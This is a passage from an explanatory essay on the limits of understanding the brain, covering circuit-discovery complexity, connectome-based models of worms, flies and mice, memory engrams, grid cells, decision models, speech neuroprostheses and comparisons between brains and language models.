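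She also makes a stronger claim, that complexity is "an insurmountable obstacle" to a single theory of how the brain produces cognition. The philosopher Carrie Figdor asked why it should be insurmountable, and Chirimuuta defended the claim in a reply to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*. Her argument has three premises:

1. A theory explains something only if the best-qualified specialists can understand it.
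2. Humans cannot make sense of relationships that need more than about ten dimensions to depict.
3. The brain activity that matters for a task probably has more dimensions than that, especially outside the laboratory.

She concludes that people can have partial theories of the brain but not a unified one.

Figdor rejects the first premise because she thinks a theory might explain the brain without anyone finding it comprehensible. In a later discussion of the book, the philosopher Zoe Drayson similarly argues that a very convoluted theory can still give people knowledge of the world as it is. Haueis summarises that discussion in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*.

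The second premise seems more doubtful. Few people can picture even four dimensions, but physicists describe a gas with several numbers for every molecule and still prove things about how it will behave, because their equations work in any number of dimensions. Chirimuuta shows more convincingly that a neat result from the laboratory may not hold elsewhere. Researchers can check this by recording from animals that move freely.

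Complex models have a drawback. Chirimuuta's *Prediction vs. Understanding* describes a trade-off in which models that predict neural responses better do less to help scientists understand those responses. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives an example from astronomy. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, learned to predict planets' movements from simulated orbits without learning the laws that govern them.

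### How many experiments it takes to find a circuit

Researchers might have too many experiments to do even if they could do any they liked. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagined scientists who have an animal's full connectome, can record every neuron, and can silence or stimulate any group of neurons at will. Each experiment shows whether the animal can still do something, such as recognise a smell. The scientists want to find, for instance, the smallest group of neurons that can produce the behaviour when all the others are silent.

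No one could try every group of neurons, even in the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons form 2<sup>302</sup> possible groups, or about 8 × 10<sup>90</sup>. But a search can be easy even when it has a vast number of possible answers. A phone finds the shortest route across a city almost immediately, even though there may be astronomically many routes, because it doesn't have to check most of them.

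To show that circuit searches have no such shortcut, Ramaswamy used *NP-complete* problems. Checking a proposed solution to one of these is quick, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A quick method for any one NP-complete problem would yield quick methods for all of them. Computer scientists write this possibility as P = NP, and most think it is false.

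Ramaswamy showed how to turn any case of an NP-complete problem into a neural circuit. A quick method for finding the smallest sufficient group in every circuit would therefore solve the original problem quickly too, so no such method exists unless P = NP. Ramaswamy also states that the number of experiments must grow exponentially. That claim requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, though many computer scientists accept that assumption too.

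In practice, researchers would run out of time even if the number of experiments didn't grow exponentially with the number of neurons. At one experiment per second, silencing each of a person's 86 billion neurons just once would take about 2,700 years.

A less ambitious search takes surprisingly few experiments, fewer than 40 for 100 billion neurons. Researchers list the neurons in any order and silence the first half of the list. If the behaviour survives, they extend the silenced stretch by half of what remains, and if it disappears, they restore half of that stretch. By continuing to halve the uncertain part of the list, they reach a point where silencing one more neuron abolishes the behaviour. The neurons still active at that point are sufficient for the behaviour, and the group cannot do without that one neuron, though it may include many others that do nothing useful. Ramaswamy calls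 such a group quasi-minimal.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for artificial networks, in which researchers can inspect every connection. "Intractable" in this table means intractable unless P = NP:

| Search | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A group of limited size that reproduces the network's output on a given input by itself | Intractable |
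| A group of limited size whose removal changes that output | Intractable |
| A group of limited size that shares a neuron with every sufficient group | Intractable |
| A sufficient group for a given input, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Tractable |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Tractable |

Finding a small group that works on every possible input is even harder. It remains hard even if the network is shallow or the group only has to be close to the smallest. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already proved that approximation does not remove the difficulty of understanding cognition circuit by circuit.

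Tractable searches tend to be less informative. Neurons that respond to one kind of input are easy to find, but much the same method picked out the chip's misleading "brightness" transistors. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that a popular automated method, which removes one component of a network at a time, is suited to finding quasi-minimal groups. They think this helps explain why the circuits it finds can match a network on tested inputs but fail on others.

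These proofs of intractability are about the worst case. In 2020, reviewers for the journal eLife stressed in their letter on Ramaswamy's *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* that the proof shows only that some circuits are hard, and that the brain's circuits may not be among them. They gave the example of 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that involves choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With few conditions, almost any choice works, and with very many, a contradiction usually turns up quickly. Randomly generated cases are typically hard only in a narrow range between these extremes.

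Evolution and development produce only a tiny fraction of all possible circuits, so brains may well be easier to understand than the worst case. But nobody has shown that they are. Ramaswamy found it worrying that the provably hard circuits look fairly simple. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, such as redundancy, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

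The eLife reviewers' other objection is more damaging to the claim that we cannot understand the brain. They noted that someone might understand a circuit, in the usual sense of knowing what it computes and how, without being able to answer any of Ramaswamy's questions. For example, researchers explained how the barn owl locates sounds without ever finding the smallest set of neurons that could do it.

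### Limits on recording and stimulating neurons

Ramaswamy's imaginary scientists could record and control every neuron at once, but physics may prevent real scientists from doing this in a human brain. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries asks what would follow if a full causal account of behaviour required recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons while stimulating another large fraction. He supposes that only light could do both precisely enough.

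Brain tissue scatters the near-infrared light used for deep imaging after very roughly a fifth of a millimetre, on average. The share of light still travelling in a straight line falls exponentially with depth, to e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7%, after one millimetre. After a centimetre it is e<sup>−50</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>, which is effectively nothing. Researchers can use brighter light or push lenses deeper into the brain, but both change the activity they want to measure. Brighter light heats the tissue, which can make neurons fire or stop them from firing, and inserting a lens destroys neurons in its path.

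The problem is much less severe in small, transparent animals. As Ramaswamy notes, researchers have already imaged activity across the brains of larval zebrafish while stimulating or silencing chosen neurons. For human brains, Humphries's argument depends on assuming both that any method must rely on light and that an explanation requires recording so many neurons at once, and either assumption may be wrong.

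The more closely neurons' activities are related, the fewer neurons researchers need to record. Gao and Ganguli simulated a network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confined its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers were therefore enough to describe the activity of all 5,000 neurons, and apart from noise, the activity of a small sample of neurons was enough to work out the rest. If brain activity during a task is similarly constrained, researchers can learn a great deal from a small fraction of the neurons. But they will need to record far more if Chirimuuta is right that brain activity has many more dimensions outside the laboratory.

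## Wiring diagrams and working models of worm, fly and mouse brains

Researchers who map a brain's wiring avoid most of these limits because they work on a dead animal. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Such a map can leave out a lot, as the first animal mapped this way shows.

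### What the worm's map leaves out

Researchers published the wiring of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. A laptop could easily run a model of that size, yet forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models built on the map that reproduce particular behaviours. But the functions of many of the neurons are still unknown, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024).

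The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gave several reasons in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. The map did not record whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Most of the worm's neurons do not fire spikes, the brief electrical pulses that standard models assume. The neurons also fall into about a hundred types, so almost every left-right pair may need its own model. Human brains have far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so Seung expected wiring to matter more in people than in worms. If he is right, the worm is a harder test of the method than its size suggests.

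Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated one neuron at a time for up to half a second, and watched the others for changes in calcium, a sign of activity. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 6% of these pairs passed their strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram showed no response.

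A direct comparison with the map would be unfair because signals can also take indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore put the connectome into a standard simulation, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses and signs based on gene expression, and calculated how each neuron should respond. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Over all pairs, though, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements helped, but the agreement remained poor.

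Part of the remaining gap comes from signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues activated it. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses of three types of neuron shrank or vanished. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, about as quickly as other pairs do. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since partly filled the gap with a draft map of one large class of these chemical signals.

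The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. They improve prediction more than explanation, because each measured response combines every route between two neurons and doesn't show which one the signal took. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain normally crawls at no more than a fifth of the usual speed, so healthy worms may differ. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

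### A fly brain built from its wiring

Mapping has proved more useful for the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome into a working model with few additions.

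Each neuron in their model has a voltage that incoming signals push up or down. When the signals stop, the voltage drifts back to a resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets. All the neurons follow the same rule with the same settings. The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others is set by its chemical transmitter, which software predicts from microscope images. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which is the same for every synapse in the model.

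The researchers then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also made a new prediction about a poorly understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work suggested attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution. As the model also predicted, activating them did not fully suppress the response to strong sugar.

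In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the model and in real flies:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was correct for 95% of the types, but answering "no extension" every time would have been correct for 87%. Its main success was that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension did so. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% held, or 84% if this experiment is excluded.

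Some of the failures have a clear cause. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real fly, a neuron can trigger feeding by silencing another neuron that suppresses feeding. One of the neuron types that the model missed may work this way. Another seems to depend on neuropeptides, which are among the chemicals that the worm's wiring diagram omits.

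Shiu and colleagues used their model to explain as well as predict activity in the circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to one neuron in this circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first group strongly activated that neuron in the model, and recordings from flies agreed, although the wiring map alone would suggest that both groups should. The researchers then found three inhibitory neurons that receive signals from the second group and connect to the same target. When they silenced these three in the model, the second group could activate the target too. This suggests that the inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, though the researchers had not yet tried silencing them in living flies.

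Feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, and their sensory and motor neurons are known. Success with them is weak evidence that the same simple model would reproduce learning or navigation, which depend more on the fly's past and internal state.

### Adding a task to the map

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) left the neurons' properties unspecified and used training to determine them, rather than giving every neuron the same properties.

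Their model covers 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves only 734 unknown numbers. The wiring map determined the network's structure. The researchers then trained the network to work out how things move in video clips, assuming that the real circuit does roughly the same. This task specified what the network should compute, which is Marr's computational level. They used no recordings of neurons in the training.

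They trained 50 copies of the model and compared them with results from 26 published studies. Some neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and the median prediction across the copies was correct for all 32 cell types that experimenters had tested. The model also predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons respond to motion in particular directions, as they are known to do. Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring map and training on the task. With random properties in place of trained ones, the model could still tell which neurons respond to brightening and which to darkening, but it did badly at predicting which respond to the direction of motion. It also predicted activity poorly when it was trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which.

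The copies also differed in how a subtype called T4c behaved. In real flies it responds to upward motion, but it did so in only some of the copies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest to neither. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the copies with the correct response did only slightly better than the others. Networks with the same wiring and almost the same performance can therefore work differently inside, and a few recordings from the real neuron are a much safer way to choose between them than task error. Choosing the copies in which T4c responded correctly also gave the correct behaviour for two of the types that feed into it.

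Lappalainen and colleagues then examined how the best copies detect motion. A T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from a point to one side. When an edge moves in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition can cancel it, but the two overlap when the edge moves the other way. This explanation is as clear as the one for how barn owls locate sounds. But experimenters had already found much the same mechanism in flies, so Lappalainen's team knew what to look for.

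Researchers can also use a map to propose explanations without running a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six types of fly neuron belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. He presented this as a prediction for experimenters to test.

### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae when virtual dust settled on them, and then ate. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

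Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It explains that the team joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons in the brain model, and a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain then steer the body. The team set by hand how strongly each of these command neurons affects the body. They also included Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but called its activity "decorative" because it barely influenced the fly's behavior.

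The brain model sent signals equivalent to "go forward" or "turn left" to controllers that other researchers had already trained to walk like a fly, and these controllers moved the legs. In a real fly, the legs are controlled by about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The virtual fly also had no hunger, learning or escape behaviour.

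Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a related point by connecting a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and training an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked, even though worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used the same kind of training, deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's account describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, lifelike walking is poor evidence that the brain model is accurate. Eon could test how much the wiring matters by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did.

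Newer maps include the missing nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole central nervous system of a male fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, by another team, also maps the brain and nerve cord together. It suggests that motor neurons are influenced mainly by sensors in the same part of the body, through local loops that longer-range circuits link together. If so, a model in which the brain directs a passive body misses much of how a fly controls itself.

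The male map also inspired hobbyists, who soon had "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not use the connectome for the whole path from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one piece of music and failed on others. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

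### The digital twin of a mouse's visual cortex

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Before removing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of more than 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers can therefore compare what neurons do with how they connect in the same animal.

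The most accurate model of these responses does not use the wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that takes in a video and outputs the activity of each recorded neuron. Its core learned what the visual responses of several mice have in common, so fitting the model to a new mouse takes relatively little data. The researchers fitted it to the MICrONS mouse and called the result a digital twin.

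The twin predicted responses to natural videos across several visual areas better than earlier models. It was also accurate for types of images absent from its training, including still pictures and noise patterns. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports the same for drifting striped patches and moving dots. These results matter because a model that had learned only the regularities of natural videos would probably fail on moving dots.

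Even so, the twin predicts responses without explaining them. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. The twin is a simulation of one part of the brain, and its internal units do not correspond to the mouse's neurons. A researcher who asked why a certain neuron responds to a certain video would have to explain the twin's network as well as the mouse's.

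However, the second network is much easier to experiment on. *Functional bipartite invariance* used a predictive model to test 10,000 image fragments on each neuron, far more than a mouse would tolerate. It describes neurons whose field of view has two parts, one that requires a fixed pattern and another where the pattern can vary. People can understand this description of what the neurons detect without running the model.

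*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to natural videos tend to connect to one another, both within a visual area and between areas. Researchers had already seen this pattern in small patches of cortex, and the MICrONS data show that it holds much more widely. The rule summarises a vast number of connections in a sentence, but it does not reveal what the connected neurons compute together.

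### The cost of a whole mouse or human map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 per neuron for recent work on larval zebrafish. At the zebrafish rate, mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost about $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron fell again by the same factor as it did between the worm and the zebrafish, mapping a human brain would cost roughly $50 billion.

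Labour is the other large expense. According to Mineault, people spent 33 person-years correcting the first version of the FlyWire map. The same effort per neuron would take about 17,000 person-years for a mouse and 20 million for a human. These figures are rough, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than a fly's and so slower to check, while better software could remove most of the work. One promising method labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that a computer can match up fragments of the same neuron. The images would also need up to exabytes (millions of terabytes) of storage, even for a small mammal.

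Forecasts of when a working brain model will exist deserve caution. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that, as of March 2026, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first demonstrating faithful emulations of the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fly to find out which biological details matter.

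Lack of data is now a bigger obstacle to emulating a brain than lack of computing power. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, but with highly simplified neurons and without the data needed to make them resemble any actual brain. No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag far behind mapping for the foreseeable future. Anyone who wanted to emulate a human brain would therefore have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which researchers cannot yet do reliably even for the 302 neurons of a worm.

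## What has been explained of memory, decision, language and consciousness

The fly circuits that researchers understand best produce behaviour close to reflexes. Higher cognition, which includes memory, decision, reasoning, language and planning, is a harder test of whether people can understand the brain. Nobody has a wiring map of a whole mouse or human brain, so most of what researchers know about these abilities comes from experiments on one ability at a time.

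### Bringing back a memory with light

An *engram* is the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes three tests for showing that particular cells hold a memory. The cells should be active when the animal learns and recalls, blocking them should interfere with recall, and activating them artificially should cause recall. For a long time nobody could carry out the third test, because an engram's cells are scattered among others that look just like them.

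Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, solved this by labelling the cells. They used the gene *c-fos*, which turns on in recently active neurons. In their mice, the activity that turns on *c-fos* also makes the neuron produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that causes it to fire under blue light. Doxycycline, a drug in the mice's food, blocks production of this protein, so the researchers could choose when to label cells by removing the drug for two days. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the cells become active when a mouse is in any one place.

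During the drug-free period the mice received electric shocks in one box. The researchers then restored the drug and put the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened to them. When the light came on, the mice froze, a sign of fear, but only about 15% of the time, compared with about 60% for mice that return to the place where they received shocks. A shorter drug-free period, which labelled fewer irrelevant cells, raised freezing to about 25%, and stimulating both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%.

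Light did not cause freezing in mice that had been through the same procedure without shocks, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked channelrhodopsin, so neither the light itself nor the activation of just any cells was frightening. The most informative control group had received shocks in one box, but their labelled cells were those active during a visit to a different, harmless box. Light did not make these mice freeze either, which showed that freezing depended on which cells fired.

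A year later the same laboratory implanted a false memory. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box. The next day they gave the mice shocks in a second box while reactivating those cells with light. The mice then froze when returned to the first box, but not in a third. The method worked in the dentate gyrus but failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The groups of cells that two boxes activate overlap by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, and Ramirez and colleagues suspected that the timing of the cells' firing carries more of the information in CA1. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* cites later studies that give this idea some support, in which CA1 cells responded better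 to 4 pulses of light per second than to the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus.

Suppressing labelled cells during recall weakens the fear, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. Mice forget what frightened them in infancy, much as people forget their early childhood. Yet *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes adult mice that froze when light reactivated cells labelled when the mice were 17 days old. At least some forgetting is therefore a failure to retrieve a memory that is still there.

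An experimenter can replay a memory this way without knowing how the cells represent it, just as anyone can play a record without knowing how a groove encodes sound. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of its connections, but there was no consensus on which features of the connections matter, or at what scale. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) still calls the engram a hypothetical construct, and warns that relying only on interventions such as replaying memories leaves the field "data-rich but understanding-poor".

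### How the brain keeps track of place

Researchers know much more about how the brain represents an animal's position. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described *place cells*, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2005 the group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described *grid cells* in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

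A single grid cell fires in the same way at every point of its lattice, so its firing alone can't identify the rat's location. But grid cells come in groups, called modules, with different spacings, and a combination of modules is much less ambiguous. If a rat is on a straight track and three modules have patterns that repeat every 30, 40 and 70 centimetres, the first two together repeat only every 120 centimetres, and all three only every 840. A few modules with short spacings can therefore represent position over a long distance, as Ila Fiete and colleagues pointed out in 2008.

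Theorists also proposed how a module might work. In their models, the neurons' connections sustain a single bump of activity, and signals about the animal's speed and direction push the bump along. Because the grid pattern repeats in two directions, the bump moves over a surface that joins up with itself in both, as a doughnut's does. In 2022 the Mosers' group and their collaborators tested this prediction by recording from hundreds of grid cells at once, and found that a module's activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. The activity stayed on this surface while the rats slept, when there were no surroundings to track, which suggests that the brain's own connections produce the shape.

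This is among the best explanations in neuroscience. It covers both the problem (keeping track of position) and a plausible procedure for solving it, and it reduces the activity of hundreds of neurons to two numbers that people can reason about. But nobody has yet traced the connections that the models require, and explaining how a rat keeps track of its position is still far from explaining how a person remembers an event such as a wedding.

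### Adding up evidence until there is enough

For simple decisions, psychologists worked out a procedure first and neuroscientists then went looking for it in the brain. Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots and must judge whether they are drifting left or right. In the *drift-diffusion model*, the brain keeps a running total of the evidence, *x*, which starts at zero. Over each short interval Δ*t* the total changes as follows:

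*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>old</sub> + *v*Δ*t* + noise

Here *v* is the strength of the evidence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, and the noise is random and averages zero. The monkey chooses right if *x* reaches a threshold *a*, and left if it reaches −*a*.

In a simpler version, each glimpse of the dots adds 1 to the total if it suggests rightward motion and subtracts 1 if it suggests leftward motion, and each glimpse is correct 60% of the time. With a threshold of 3, the glimpses right, right, left, right, right give totals of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, so the monkey chooses right after five. Any sequence that ends at 3 has three more glimpses for right than for left. It is therefore (0.6/0.4)<sup>3</sup>, or 3.375, times as likely if the dots are moving right as if they are moving left, which makes the choice correct 77% of the time. Decisions take about 8 glimpses on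 average. Raising the threshold to 6 increases accuracy to 92%, but the average decision takes about 25 glimpses.

According to the model, people make more mistakes when they hurry because they lower the threshold. The model also explains why weak evidence makes decisions slower and less accurate, and it fits the spread of response times well with a few adjustable numbers. A brain might work this way because the rule is efficient. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for a problem like the one with the glimpses, no other rule reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations on average.

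Finding the running total in the brain has been harder. Michael Shadlen and his colleagues recorded neurons in LIP, a region of the monkey's parietal cortex. Average firing climbed faster when the motion was stronger, and reached about the same level just before each choice, as the total should. But the average over many trials would also climb smoothly if a neuron jumped suddenly from low to high activity at a different moment in each trial, and in 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that many LIP neurons behave like that. In 2024, Shadlen's group published recordings of many LIP neurons at once, which showed a signal that drifts and wavers on single trials, much as the model predicts.

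Even then, a signal that looks like the running total need not be the one the animal uses. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced LIP in monkeys and found no measurable effect on their judgements of motion, although silencing an area that detects motion badly impaired those judgements. Danique Jeurissen and colleagues later found that inactivating LIP biased monkeys' choices, but the bias faded within a session while the neurons were still inactive, apparently because other areas had taken over. This may be why LIP had seemed unnecessary. It also makes such experiments harder to interpret in general, because quick compensation can hide what a disabled part of the brain normally does.

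### A map of decisions across the mouse brain

Most of these studies recorded from one or two regions that the researchers already suspected. Twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration instead recorded almost everywhere in the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combines recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas, including 75,708 neurons that the researchers could clearly separate from their neighbours. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. On some trials the patch was invisible, but the mice still chose correctly 59% of the time because they had learned which side had recently been more likely.

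In the first 100 milliseconds after the patch appeared, the firing of only 0.5% of neurons depended on which side it was on. In the last 100 milliseconds before the mouse moved, the firing of 4% depended on which way it was about to turn the wheel, even after the researchers allowed for the patch and the recent odds. These neurons were spread across the brain. Some of the strongest signals came from the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, whereas much of the earlier research had concentrated on the cortex.

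Meshulam and colleagues conclude that no small set of brain systems handles the task alone. If so, the brain will be harder to divide into parts that separate specialists can explain. But the map shows only where choice signals are present, not which of them the choice depends on. Once a mouse has settled on a movement, its brain may send copies of the command to many regions, and researchers cannot tell these copies from deliberation in the recordings. Jonas and Kording met the same problem in a microchip, where some transistors tracked the brightness of the screen without helping to set it.

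The map also pools recordings from many animals, mostly made with two probes at a time. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two newer probes, each with four times the capacity, to follow where and when decision signals arise as mice perform complex sequences of licks. Recordings like these should help establish the order of events, but researchers will still need to silence regions to find out which ones matter.

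### Turning brain activity into words

No other animal has human language, so researchers cannot study it with the methods they use on mice. Some of the best evidence comes from people with paralysis who have volunteered for brain implants. In 2023 *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* described a participant who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Tiny electrodes in her brain recorded the activity of neurons while she tried to speak. An artificial neural network converted the recordings into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model then computed the most likely sequence of words.

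The system produced 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. It got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% wrong with 125,000. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported a system for a man with ALS that got about 2.5% of words wrong with the larger vocabulary. The man used it at home for everyday conversation.

*Inner speech*, the silent voice in which many people think, is harder to decode. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024) reports a test with six words and two made-up ones, in which guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The system identified 79% of one participant's silent words but only 23% of the other's. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports decoding whole sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary, with about 26% of words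 wrong in the best result. It also discusses the privacy risk that an implant meant for attempted speech might pick up words the user never intended to say.

These findings show that speech produces orderly patterns of brain activity. The 2023 recordings revealed a detailed code for the movements that make each sound, still intact years after the participant became paralysed. Some of the accuracy, however, comes from the language model's statistics about which words usually go together, so it overstates how much the electrodes pick up. The code is also mostly for how to say a word, and does not explain why the speaker chose that word or how she understood the question she was answering. Mark Walton, one of the researchers the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interviewed, wondered whether neuroscience would ever contribute anything useful to understanding how great novels come about.

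### What a match with language models explains

Researchers have turned to artificial language models to study how the brain handles meaning and grammar. They record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, and run the same text through a model. They then fit a formula that predicts the response at each place in the brain from the activity of the model's units, and test it on sentences not used in the fitting. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way. In one set of brain scans, the best models predicted almost all the variation that could be predicted given the noise. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to match the brain better, so the team suggested that the brain's language system is also built for prediction.

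Others doubt that the match means so much. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth pointed out that features useful for guessing the next word are also useful for many other language tasks, including translation, so a brain could have them without guessing words. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found a more basic problem in 2024. Some tests had put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting data and the test data, and brain scans taken close together resemble one another whatever the person is reading. When they kept the passages apart, the length of a sentence, its position in the passage and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of what the model GPT-2 XL could predict.

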